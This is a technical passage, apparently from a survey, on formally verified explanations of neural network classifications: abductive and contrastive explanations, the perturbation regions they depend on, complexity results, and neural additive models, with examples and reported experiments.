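The second step never has to test the features in Y, because every sufficient set for w contains them. Suppose a sufficient set A lacked one. The input with w's values on A and v's values everywhere else would have class q, because A is sufficient, but it would differ from v only in features that are in both Y and A. A smaller set than Y could then flip the class, so Y would not be a contrastive explanation.

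The choice of witness affects how many other features must stay fixed. Suppose the small network's input is (1, 0.2, 0), where f is −0.3. Raising x₃ to 0.4 flips the class only if neither x₁ nor x₂ falls by much, so both belong to the support. Raising x₃ to 0.6 flips the class whatever x₁ and x₂ are. A nearer counterfactual can therefore have a weaker guarantee. Ignatiev and colleagues' method doesn't minimize distance, but an optional extra MILP call moves the witness further from the boundary by changing only the features in Y.

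The experiments used 21 tabular data sets with 7 to 60 features and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The method finished for all 3,755 predictions, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. The counterfactuals changed a median of one feature and an average of about two.

The guaranteed regions were narrow, though. The average support contained about 21 features, so a person would have to keep most of her data exactly as it was. Only 17% of the features were free on average, and in 22% of cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the witness. The solver had placed about a third of the witnesses right at the boundary. With the extra call, 22% of the features were free, and the share of counterfactuals with no free feature fell to 12%. For tree ensembles, 58% of the features were free without the extra call.

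Ignatiev and colleagues also ran three heuristic methods on the same networks:

| Method | Results with a new class | Features changed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactuals | 100% | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 98% | 9.8 |
| Wachter | 89% | 20.1 |

The method of Wachter and colleagues minimizes total change, so counting changed features puts it at a disadvantage. DiCE is a fairer comparison, and on average it changed as few features as the formal method. On one data set of DNA sequences, DiCE changed 4.2 features and the formal method changed 6.1. This can happen because the formal method's contrastive explanations are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

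A verifier can also widen a heuristic counterfactual by computing an abductive explanation for the point the heuristic returned. With DiCE, this left 22% of the features free, the same as the improved conjunctive counterfactuals, and took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.39. In 9% of cases, the abductive explanation omitted a feature that DiCE had changed, so the new class didn't depend on that change. Conjunctive counterfactuals can't have this flaw, because every sufficient set for the witness contains all of Y.

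### Ruling out one chosen class

Conjunctive counterfactuals can target a particular class q, for example to show how a stop sign could become a "60 km/h" sign. By contrast, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that takes a class t the user considers dangerous and finds a set A of features that can change without producing t. It guarantees that if the features in A move by at most ε and all others stay fixed, the score of t remains below that of the original class. The result is an "even if" statement and contains no change that flips the decision.

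ViTaX uses the gradient of t's score to rank the features by how strongly they affect that score. A binary search then finds how many features from the top of the list can vary together before the proof fails. With 784 pixels, this takes about ten verifier calls. The guarantee concerns only t, so a third class could still overtake the original one.

Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX finds sets of 121 pixels on average for MNIST in 12 seconds, compared with 472 pixels and 700 seconds for VeriX. The two sizes measure different things, although Wang and colleagues present the smaller sets as more concise explanations. VeriX returns a sufficient set, so a small set is a short explanation. ViTaX returns pixels that can safely vary, so a small set means that the proof fails when only slightly more of the most sensitive pixels vary.

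## Which inputs the guarantee covers

Every definition so far refers to D, the region of allowed inputs. For the small network, D has been the largest possible region, where each feature can take any value from 0 to 1. An explanation depends on D as well as on the network. A larger region can contain more counterexamples, so a set of features that is sufficient over a region is also sufficient over any part of it that contains the explained input. A set that is sufficient over the part may not be sufficient over the whole region. Enlarging the region can therefore never make the smallest explanation smaller.

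Most inputs in such a full region will never occur. If every pixel of a digit may take any brightness independently of its neighbors, nearly all the resulting images look like static. A sufficient set has to rule out every one of these images that the network would assign to another digit. This is one likely reason the first formal explanations of MNIST images were so large. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that guarantees over whole domains are commonly criticized for leading to very large or uninformative explanations.

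### A limit on how far features may move

The usual remedy is to limit the free features to a perturbation radius ε, as VeriX does. A set S is then sufficient if

The guarantee covers every input in the domain D that has the same values as the explained input v on the features in the explanation S and differs from v by at most ε on each of the other features. The network κ assigns all of these inputs to the same class, c.

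Huang and Marques-Silva studied this restriction in 2023. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous conference submission, calls the resulting explanations distance-restricted explanations.

In the small network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5, and the class is 0 unless f is above 0. At the input (1, 0, 0), x₁ is already at its maximum, while x₂ and x₃ can each rise to ε. With everything free, f is at most 2ε − 0.5. If either x₂ or x₃ is fixed at 0, f is at most ε − 0.5. The explanations therefore change at two values of the radius:

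| Radius ε | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | the empty set | none |
| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₂, x₃} |
| above 0.5 | {x₂, x₃} | {x₂}, {x₃} |

Hitting-set duality holds in every row. Changing the radius can even swap the abductive and contrastive explanations. At ε = 0.4, fixing either feature guarantees the class, so both must move to flip it. At ε = 0.6, both features must stay fixed to guarantee the class, because moving either one can flip it.

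The first row is about adversarial robustness. A network is robust at an input if changing the features by up to ε each never changes the class, which is equivalent to the empty set being sufficient. The threshold of 0.25 is also the distance to the nearest counterfactual in the previous section, measured by the largest change to any single feature. Beyond that distance the network is no longer robust, and an abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that we can hold fixed to make it robust again. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, point out that finding such an explanation is arguably harder than verifying robustness, since it takes many robustness queries.

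No theory determines what ε should be. If the features are measurements, the instrument's error is a natural choice. For images, ε could be the largest change to a pixel that a person wouldn't notice. A single radius for a whole data set affects inputs differently, because some lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Wu and colleagues excluded images from the VeriX+ experiments if their explanations would have been empty.

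An empty explanation shows that the prediction is robust to changes of up to ε, but it gives no reason for it. To get a reason, the user has to raise ε until some features become necessary. If an explanation has to contain every feature, changing any one of them by at most ε can flip the class. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of a ten-word film review, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation was the whole review, so moving the numerical representation of any one word, even "of", by up to 0.1 could flip the prediction. This is a useful warning about the network, but it doesn't show which words mattered.

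A smaller radius doesn't necessarily make an explanation faster to compute. Kolárik and colleagues ran VeriX with radii of 0.5%, 5% and 100%, and it was faster at the larger ones. Counterexamples are probably easier to find when the features can vary more.

### Neighborhoods of words

A radius is hard to interpret for text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and changing those numbers slightly usually gives a point that corresponds to no word. La Malfa and colleagues therefore define a word's neighborhood using the k words with the closest embeddings. The word's embedding may take any value in the smallest box that contains those k embeddings.

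Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "good" at (1, 1) and its two nearest words, "great" and "fine", at (1.5, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.9). The box runs from 0.6 to 1.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.9 to 1.2 in the second. A proof over this box covers both replacements, in every combination with replacements elsewhere in the text. It also covers points such as (1.5, 0.9), which don't correspond to any word. The guarantee is therefore valid for real word swaps, but an explanation may contain words that would not be needed if only real swaps were considered. La Malfa and colleagues found k easier to choose than ε, and they accept this drawback because verifiers handle boxes efficiently.

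The guarantee also depends on how the embeddings were trained. These experiments use embeddings trained on the sentiment task itself, and this training tends to move words with the same sentiment closer together. The neighbors of a positive word are then mostly other positive words, so replacing it with a neighbor is less likely to change the prediction than replacing it with an arbitrary word.

La Malfa and colleagues experimented on 40 film reviews and tweets, with networks that read up to 100 words. They searched for smallest explanations with the hitting-set loop and with a branch-and-bound search. When the boxes were large, the loop often failed to converge until they gave it batches of adversarial examples that changed only a few words. This fits the earlier observation that counterexamples with few changes rule out more candidates.

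La Malfa and colleagues also compared their explanations with Anchors. For fully connected networks, the anchors had an average precision of 0.996 on reviews and 0.975 on tweets, meaning that the prediction almost always stayed the same when the other words were randomly replaced. But only 12.5% and 7.5% of them, respectively, were sufficient sets when each free word could range over a box built from 15 neighbors. For convolutional networks and 25 neighbors, the figures were 0% and 5.4%. The comparison may not be fair, since Anchors does not offer this kind of guarantee, as they acknowledge. Their algorithm can also extend an anchor with the fewest words needed to make it sufficient.

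Explanations can also be used to test for bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can flip it. This happens exactly when the remaining words are not a sufficient set, so one call to a complete verifier is enough to check. The answer again depends on the region. Names in a review were indispensable in two of their examples, one with boxes built from 27 neighbors and the other with boxes built from 375. A box that contains 375 words can include points that are nothing like a name, so the second result is weaker evidence of bias.

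### Excluding impossible inputs

Even a small region can contain combinations of input values that never occur. Suppose that in the small network x₂ is an applicant's total work experience and x₃ is the time in the current job, on the same scale. Then x₃ can never exceed x₂, but the explanations so far have had to hold even for inputs where it does.

Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, give the definition that leaves such people out. Let ς(x) be 1 if x is possible and 0 if it isn't. A set S is sufficient if

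∀x ∈ D: [ς(x) = 1, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S] → κ(x) = c.

With the constraint x₃ ≤ x₂, fixing x₂ at 0 also forces x₃ to be 0. So {x₂} is sufficient at (1, 0, 0), where {x₂, x₃} was needed without the constraint. The only contrastive explanation is now {x₂}, because x₃ can't rise while x₂ stays at 0. The deletion algorithm still works, since fixing another feature only removes inputs from consideration.

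The shorter explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know the constraint. The network's output still depends on x₃, and the explanation omits x₃ only because x₂ determines its value here. The same happens with any two features that carry the same information, since an explanation can include either one and omit the other.

Solvers accept constraints like x₃ ≤ x₂ directly, as they do for counterfactuals. Interval bound propagation ignores them because it treats each feature's range separately. Its proofs remain valid, but it may fail to free a feature that could be freed. Writing ς down is the harder problem. Rules about age, job history or one-of-several categories are easy to state, but nobody has a formula for which pixel arrays are photographs of traffic signs.

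### Guarantees for most inputs

Probabilistic explanations deal with unrealistic inputs in another way, by tolerating some counterexamples. They require a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold p. A set S is sufficient at level p if a random input that agrees with v on S gets the class c with probability at least p:

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) ≥ p.

When p = 1 and there are finitely many inputs, each with nonzero probability, this definition is equivalent to the ordinary one. With a lower p, the explanation can be much shorter, but the user can't tell from it which inputs are the exceptions. Anchors uses sampling to estimate the same probability, called precision.

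To see what changes, take the small network with each feature equal to 0 or 1, all eight inputs equally likely. The class is then 1 if x₃ is 1 or if x₁ and x₂ both are. For the input (1, 0, 0), which has class 0, the probabilities are:

| Fixed at their values in (1, 0, 0) | Probability of class 0 |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| x₁ | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 3/4 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 |
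| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 |

At p = 0.7, {x₃} is sufficient but its superset {x₁, x₃} is not, because x₁ = 1 makes class 0 less likely. When x₁ is free, it is often 0, and the class is then 0 whatever the value of x₂. When x₁ is fixed at 1, the class depends only on x₂, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of class 0 falls to one half. Under the ordinary definition, fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. It can do so here because a 75% share of class 0 in a collection of inputs does not guarantee the same share in every part of it.

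Without that property, the deletion algorithm can stop too early. For example, suppose a classifier has two features, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and gives class 0 if exactly one of them equals 1, and class 1 otherwise. At the input (1, 1) the class is 1. If we fix one feature at 1 and free the other, the class is 1 only if the other is also 1, which has probability 1/3. With p = 0.5, the algorithm can therefore drop neither feature, and it returns both. But if we free both, five of the nine inputs have class 1, so the empty set is sufficient. Repeating the pass doesn't help, because each single removal fails again.

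Bassan and colleagues state that greedy deletion doesn't always end in a subset-minimal set for a single prediction, and that finding such a set is NP-hard even for decision trees. They also prove that greedy deletion does return a subset-minimal global explanation, which is a set of features S that determines the class well on average over all inputs. The measure is the probability that a random input has the same class as a second random input that agrees with it on S. For the eight inputs above, this probability is 0.81 when S is {x₃} and 0.88 when S is {x₁, x₃}. Knowing x₁ makes the class harder to predict for some inputs, but it can't lower the average, which is why greedy deletion works here. However, a global explanation describes the classifier as a whole, so it doesn't tell the applicant who was refused a loan what determined her own result.

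These probabilities also depend on the input distribution. In the example, x₁ was 0 half the time. If nearly all applicants had x₁ = 1, the probability for {x₃} would be close to 1/2, so {x₃} would no longer be sufficient at p = 0.7.

### Ranges instead of exact values

The regions so far restrict the free features, while the fixed ones keep their exact values. For a patient who is 1.825 meters tall, an abductive explanation that includes height covers only people of exactly that height. An inflated explanation gives a range for each feature in the explanation, for example from 1.75 to 1.84 meters. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, define it as an abductive explanation S with a set Eᵢ of values for every feature in S, such that vᵢ is in Eᵢ and

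∀x ∈ D: [xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every i in S] → κ(x) = c.

Each Eᵢ must also be maximal, so that no value can be added to it while the others stay as they are.

One published example is a rule for grading students. The final score is the higher of two marks, the mark for an optional project and a weighted sum of 0.3 times the quiz mark, 0.6 times the exam mark and 0.1 times the homework mark. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project gets a B, and the quiz and project marks guarantee that grade whatever the exam and homework marks are. In the inflated explanation, any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 combined with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantees the same grade.

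The algorithm starts from an abductive explanation and processes its features one at a time. It raises the upper end of a feature's range in small steps, using the verifier after each step to check that the guarantee still holds, and then lowers the lower end in the same way. For a categorical feature, it tries adding each of the remaining values in turn.

As with the deletion algorithm, the result depends on the order in which the features are processed. At (1, 0, 0), the small network's abductive explanation is {x₂, x₃}. If the algorithm begins with x₂, it can extend that feature's range to [0, 0.5]. x₃ must then stay at 0, because any increase could change the decision when x₂ is 0.5. If the algorithm begins with x₃, then x₃ gets the range [0, 0.5] and x₂ must stay at 0. Letting both features range over [0, 0.25] would also be valid, and probably more useful, but this algorithm never finds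 that solution.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 38 tabular data sets, using random forests instead of neural networks. Forests are convenient because their thresholds leave only finitely many ranges to try. The algorithm could widen the explanations in all but three data sets, and it took 7 seconds on average. The time added by inflation varied a great deal. An abductive explanation took 0.19 seconds on average and an inflated one 0.40 seconds on census data, compared with 0.80 and 144 seconds on one set of breast cancer data. Izza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that inflation takes little more time than computing the abductive explanation.

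*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* reverses the procedure. The user first chooses a margin δ, and the deletion algorithm then looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the class even if each of them moves by up to δ and the free features take any value. This requires only one verifier call per feature, plus one at the start to check that a solution exists. The paper compares this method with inflation on five tabular data sets, using Marabou and networks with two layers of 10 neurons. The fixed-margin method took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds, while inflation in steps of 0.01 took 4.6 to 35 seconds. At the larger margins, the fixed-margin regions reached 20% to 50% of the volume of the inflated ones.

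The main weakness of a fixed margin is that an input may have no explanation. On data about plant leaves, with each feature ranging from 0 to 1, fewer than half the inputs had one at a margin of 0.03. Margins can also make explanations longer. The small network is a counterexample to the paper's claim that a set that is minimal with a margin is always an ordinary abductive explanation too. At the input (1, 1, 0.8), fixing x₃ alone guarantees class 1. With a margin of 0.35, x₃ could fall to 0.45, which is too low to guarantee the class by itself, and all three features must stay within their margins. The set {x₁, x₂, x₃} is therefore minimal with the margin but not without it.

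### Formulas that relate several features

A list of ranges describes a box, so it rarely matches the whole region where a network predicts a class. The small network predicts class 0 at (1, 0, 0) and still does so for every value of x₁ as long as x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.5. This condition defines a triangle in the plane of x₂ and x₃. The two inflated explanations cover the triangle's edges along the axes, and the square with sides of 0.25 covers half its area.

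In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) drop the restriction to boxes. A space explanation is any formula φ about the features such that every allowed input satisfying φ has class c. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, uses Craig interpolation to derive φ from a solver's proof. If two statements A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a third statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only the variables they share. Here A is the statement that the input is v, and B is the statement that the network assigns its input a class other than c. The shared variables are the input features, so an interpolant is a formula about the features that is true of v and rules out every counterexample.

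For (1, 0, 0), A is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0, and B requires f > 0. The proof has one branch for each state of the ReLU:

- If the neuron is inactive, B requires x₃ > 0.5, but A gives x₃ = 0.
- If it is active, B requires x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5, but A gives a sum of 1.

Each branch leaves a gap between the bound that A implies and the bound that B requires, and the algorithm sets the explanation's bound somewhere in that gap. A cautious choice stays close to the explained input and gives "x₃ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1". The loosest choice gives "x₃ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5", which here describes class 0 exactly. Either choice needs only one solver call.

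Labbaf and colleagues compared the methods on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. The averages per patient were:

| Explanation | Features not held to one exact value | Conditions in the explanation | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

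The 100% means that no feature is tied to a single value, though features may still be restricted. When Labbaf and colleagues compared the space explanations with the ranges in pairs, the regions consistently overlapped, but neither contained the other. Starting the interpolation from the ranges instead of from the single input guarantees a region that contains the ranges. This took 2.5 seconds.

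The formulas are also hard to read. The heart-attack formulas have 51 inequalities over 13 features, too many for a doctor to take in. The MNIST formulas averaged 209 inequalities, or more than 67,000 with the most generous algorithm. With one of the algorithms, removing every unnecessary inequality cut the heart-attack formulas from 51 to about 4 but raised the time from 0.04 seconds to 17 seconds. On the MNIST network and a network for obesity data, this reduction did not finish within the time limit.

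A more readable option is to fix all features but two and plot the result. In one such plot, the predicted risk rises with age and with falling blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues include this among relations that resemble the real world, but doctors usually worry about high blood pressure, so it may be safer to read the plot as describing the network rather than the real world.

When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 by 10 pixels to 50 by 50, the time for VeriX rose steeply because it makes one call per pixel, while the time for a space explanation hardly changed. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, space explanations slowed down more than VeriX.

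The neuron-activation method published by Kolárik and colleagues in September 2026 addresses this second problem. It guides the solver toward the ReLU branches of the explained input, or fixes some of them. On (1, 0, 0), the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 0, so the hidden neuron is inactive. Fixing it in that state reduces the network to f = x₃ − 0.5. Adding the neuron's own condition makes the most generous explanation "x₃ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1". This explanation is valid but covers less than before, since it excludes (1, 0.3, 0). Kolárik and colleagues advise against fixing neurons whose sums are this close to 0. Their hybrid variant also finds a nearby input with another class and does not fix any neuron whose state differs between the two inputs.

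Fixing neurons made the explanations more general on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, although one would expect the opposite. Every explanation from the variant that only guides the solver lay inside the corresponding explanation from the variant that fixes all neurons, and 95% lay inside the one from the hybrid variant. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalizes further when the constraints are simpler. The comparison used a conservative interpolation algorithm, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. With less conservative algorithms, often neither region contained the other.

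They also compared the results with VeriX on three MNIST digits by computing how far the pixels could darken without leaving the guaranteed region. With a radius of 100%, VeriX allowed only a few isolated pixels to turn black, and with 5% it allowed many pixels to darken, but only by a barely visible amount. The formulas allowed much more darkening. Three images are a small sample, but they show that a user who sets a radius must choose between allowing large changes to a few features and tiny changes to many.

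### Explanations for more than one input

A formula such as "x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.5" covers every input that satisfies it, not only the one that produced it. All of these inputs get class 0 for the same reason, and Labbaf and colleagues report that their explanations often cover many data points.

An input with missing values also represents a group of inputs, one for each way of filling in the values. Béjar and colleagues treat the missing features as free from the start and run the deletion algorithm on the rest. Since different completions may lead to different classes, they let the guarantee cover a set of acceptable classes instead of one. Their example is a decision tree for dengue fever with six features. Body temperature and one type of white blood cell are unknown for the patient, but whatever their values, the tree outputs either "likely" or "probable". The platelet count and the total white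 cell count are enough to guarantee one of these two outputs. On decision trees for five public data sets, they started with four to seven known features and found explanations that used one or two.

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* explains groups of several complete inputs with the same class. The method averages the inputs, gives each feature a margin proportional to how much it varies within the group, and uses these margins to compute an explanation for the average. The running time doesn't depend on group size. For groups of ten, the method was about ten times faster than listing all the explanations of every member.

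The guarantee covers inputs near the group's average, which may not include the group's members. In the paper's experiments, the explanations were not formally valid for every member, because the members differed by more than the margins for which an explanation could be found. The paper therefore evaluates the explanations by how well they rank features. It scores each feature by how often it occurs in abductive explanations, giving more weight to short ones, and compares the group's ranking with those of its members. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.91, depending on the data set and the margin, compared with 0.36 to 0.63 for SHAP. This measure favors a method based on abductive explanations. The margins seem to contribute little, since on three of the six data sets no margin gave a higher correlation than a margin of zero, which amounts to explaining the average input alone.

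## How hard the problem is, and networks designed to make it easier

Complexity theory helps explain why these computations can take hours. It classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here is mainly the network and its weights. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square of the input size.

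A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Can these free features change the prediction?" is in NP, with a counterexample as the certificate. For real-valued features, the certificate lists which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear problem. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Is S sufficient?" is in coNP because a counterexample certifies a "no". Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?", where a program can check each pair of choice and response in polynomial time.

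A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P and that Σ₂ᴾ is larger still, but nobody has proved either.

### Four tasks for ReLU networks

ReLU networks are hard to analyze because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂", and every other formula can be built from these two. Suppose a network computes a formula that is false when all its variables are 0. The network assigns that input to class 0, and the empty set of features is sufficient for this decision exactly when the formula is false for every assignment. A fast test of sufficiency would therefore also be a fast test of unsatisfiability, which is coNP-complete. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020)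 conclude in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete.

Finding one subset-minimal explanation is at least as hard, because for this network the deletion algorithm returns the empty set exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. But the algorithm needs only one call to a complete verifier per feature.

For smallest explanations, the difficulty depends on the quantifiers. A contrastive explanation with at most k features exists if

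∃Y ∃x: |Y| ≤ k, x differs from v only on Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The two "exists" merge into one question: is there an input that differs from v in at most k features and has another class? This problem is NP-complete. An abductive explanation with at most k features exists if

∃S ∀x: |S| ≤ k, and if x agrees with v on S, then κ(x) = c.

Here the quantifiers can't merge, because the same S has to work for every x. Even after guessing the right S, checking it is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for binary inputs, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the result to real-valued inputs.

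Under the usual assumptions, no algorithm that makes a polynomial number of verifier calls can find a smallest abductive explanation for every network. Bassan and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of n^(1/2 − δ) of the smallest is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for any δ above 0, where n is the number of input features. The theorem describes growth with n, so it gives no exact limit for a particular input size, such as 784 pixels.

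### Decision trees and linear models

Barceló and colleagues wanted to know whether the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks has a counterpart in complexity theory. For models with inputs of 0 and 1, they found:

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest contrastive explanation | P | P | NP-complete |
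| Smallest abductive explanation | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count the inputs in a class, with some features fixed | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(#P is the class of problems that count solutions, and researchers believe that it is harder than Σ₂ᴾ.)

A linear model is easy to explain because its features can be sorted by importance. Suppose the class is 1 whenever 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 4 is at least 0, and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 7. Changing x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ to 0 lowers the score by 5, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. To flip the class with as few changes as possible, we start with the largest reductions, and changing x₁ and x₂ is enough. We can free the most features by starting with the smallest reductions instead. Freeing x₄, x₃ and x₂ lowers the score by at most 6, so the class stays 1 and {x₁} is a smallest abductive explanation.

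In a decision tree, a counterexample has to end at a leaf with another class. For each such leaf, list the features whose current values conflict with the path to it. The shortest list is a smallest contrastive explanation. A sufficient set has to rule out all these leaves, so it needs a feature from every list. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore a hitting-set problem, which is why it is NP-complete even for a tree.

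Networks are harder than trees on every task in the table, but between trees and linear models, neither is always easier. The complexity classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory, which treats the number of changed features as a separate, small parameter, to show that smallest contrastive explanations are harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result rests on a further unproved assumption and applies to networks whose weights have few digits.

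### Why averages over many inputs are easier

Probabilistic explanations require a different analysis, because fixing an additional feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues treat all the variants as the task of finding a small set of features whose value, between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold. For a sufficient set, the value is the probability that the class stays the same when the features outside the set vary. For a contrastive set, it is the probability that the class changes when the features in the set vary. A local value is computed for one input, and a global value is the average over all inputs.

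The global values never fall when the set grows, for both sufficient and contrastive sets. If the features are independent, the values for sufficient sets are also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds more when the set already contains more features, while those for contrastive sets are submodular, meaning that it adds less. The local values have neither property. In the small network with eight equally likely inputs of 0 and 1, adding x₁ to a sufficient set raises the global value by 1/32 when the set is empty, by 1/16 when it already contains x₃, and by 1/8 when it contains both x₂ and x₃.

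These properties make simple algorithms reliable. If the distribution is a fixed data set, a program can compute a global value by running the network on each row. Greedy deletion for global explanations then takes polynomial time, even for a neural network, but the guarantee covers only those rows. Submodularity also lets a greedy algorithm approximate the smallest global contrastive explanation to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation unless P = NP.

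The approximation result assumes both a finite data set and independent features. If n features are strictly independent and each takes at least two values, every combination must occur in the data, which requires at least 2ⁿ rows. The logarithm of that number is proportional to n, so the guarantee is then hardly better than returning all the features.

### What hardness means for a trained network

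The theorems about neural networks concern the hardest network of each size. If P ≠ NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every network. But the theorems don't predict the running time for a particular network. The hard cases in the proofs encode logical formulas and graph problems, and there is no obvious reason why training on digits would produce them. In one of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, for example, fewer than 1% of the ReLUs were unstable on average.

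The theorems also do not show that trained networks are easy to explain. In 2018, smallest explanations for MNIST images were infeasible to compute even for networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for analyses that depend less on the worst case and more on measurable properties of a model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) takes this approach, looking for cases where an NP-hard problem becomes tractable because the explanation is small or the model has few rules.

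Another option is to choose a network whose structure makes explanations easier to find.

### Neural additive models

A neural additive model (NAM) adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which reads a single feature:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The class is 1 if f is at least 0. Suppose the explained input v has class 1, and let dᵢ be the most that fᵢ can fall when feature i moves within the perturbation radius. No feature affects another feature's network, so these losses simply add up, and a set S is sufficient exactly when

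(sum of dᵢ over the free features) ≤ f(v).

The method for linear models therefore works here too. If f(v) is 7 and the four possible losses are 5, 3, 2 and 1, we can again free everything except x₁.

Unlike in a linear model, the dᵢ are not easy to compute exactly. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, compute them only precisely enough to sort the features:

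1. For each feature, use bound propagation to find limits on the lowest value of its small network.
2. Ask the verifier whether the small network can fall below the midpoint of those limits, and keep the half that contains the lowest value. Repeat until the ranges for different features no longer overlap.
3. Sort the features by their possible losses, and use binary search to find how many from the low end can be free together. These calls concern the whole network.

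The result is a smallest explanation. A sufficient set stays sufficient if we replace one of its features with a free feature that has a larger possible loss. So if some set of a given size is sufficient, the set of that size with the largest possible losses is too.

Bassan and colleagues describe the number of calls as logarithmic, which is true only of calls on the whole network. For 30 features, the binary search makes about five of these. The sorting step often took three calls per feature in practice, or about 90 more. These can run in parallel, and each concerns a network with one input. The deletion algorithm would make only 30 calls, all on the whole network. Sorting takes longer when two features have nearly equal losses, but the number of calls is at most linear in the size of the network's description.

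Even a network with one input can be hard to verify in theory, because the binary digits of a single number can encode many yes-or-no variables. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that checking sufficiency for a NAM with real-valued inputs is still coNP-hard. If each feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all in each small network and find a smallest explanation in polynomial time.

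The February 2026 experiments used α,β-CROWN on 50 inputs from each of three tabular data sets, with a 600-second limit. Inputs were normalized, and the radius was 0.01 for Breast Cancer and 0.5 for the two credit data sets. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Data set | All features | NAM algorithm | Deletion, plain order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
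|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 4.0, 36 s | 16.6, 635 s | 16.3, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 20 | 3.8, 133 s | 12.4, 474 s | 3.8, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 23 | 5.6, 318 s | 15.6, 146 s | 9.5, 250 s |

On Breast Cancer, deletion's average times exceed the limit, so most of its runs probably stopped early and returned sets that were not yet minimal. The HELOC results are more informative. The new algorithm was slower there, but its explanations had about four fewer features than those from the better deletion order.

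The usual way to interpret a NAM is to plot each small network's output at sampled points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the computation took 5 to 7 seconds, but α,β-CROWN confirmed only 31% of the resulting sets as sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in the output, although some of the unconfirmed sets may have been sufficient even though the verifier could not prove it.

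### Features that interact

A NAM can't represent every decision. For example, no sum of separate functions of each feature can give class 1 exactly when one of two features is 1 and the other is 0. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, from November 2026, therefore studies models that also contain small networks for pairs or larger groups of features. The paper proves that finding the smallest abductive explanation is again Σ₂ᴾ-hard for these models, even if each small network takes at most some constant number of features.

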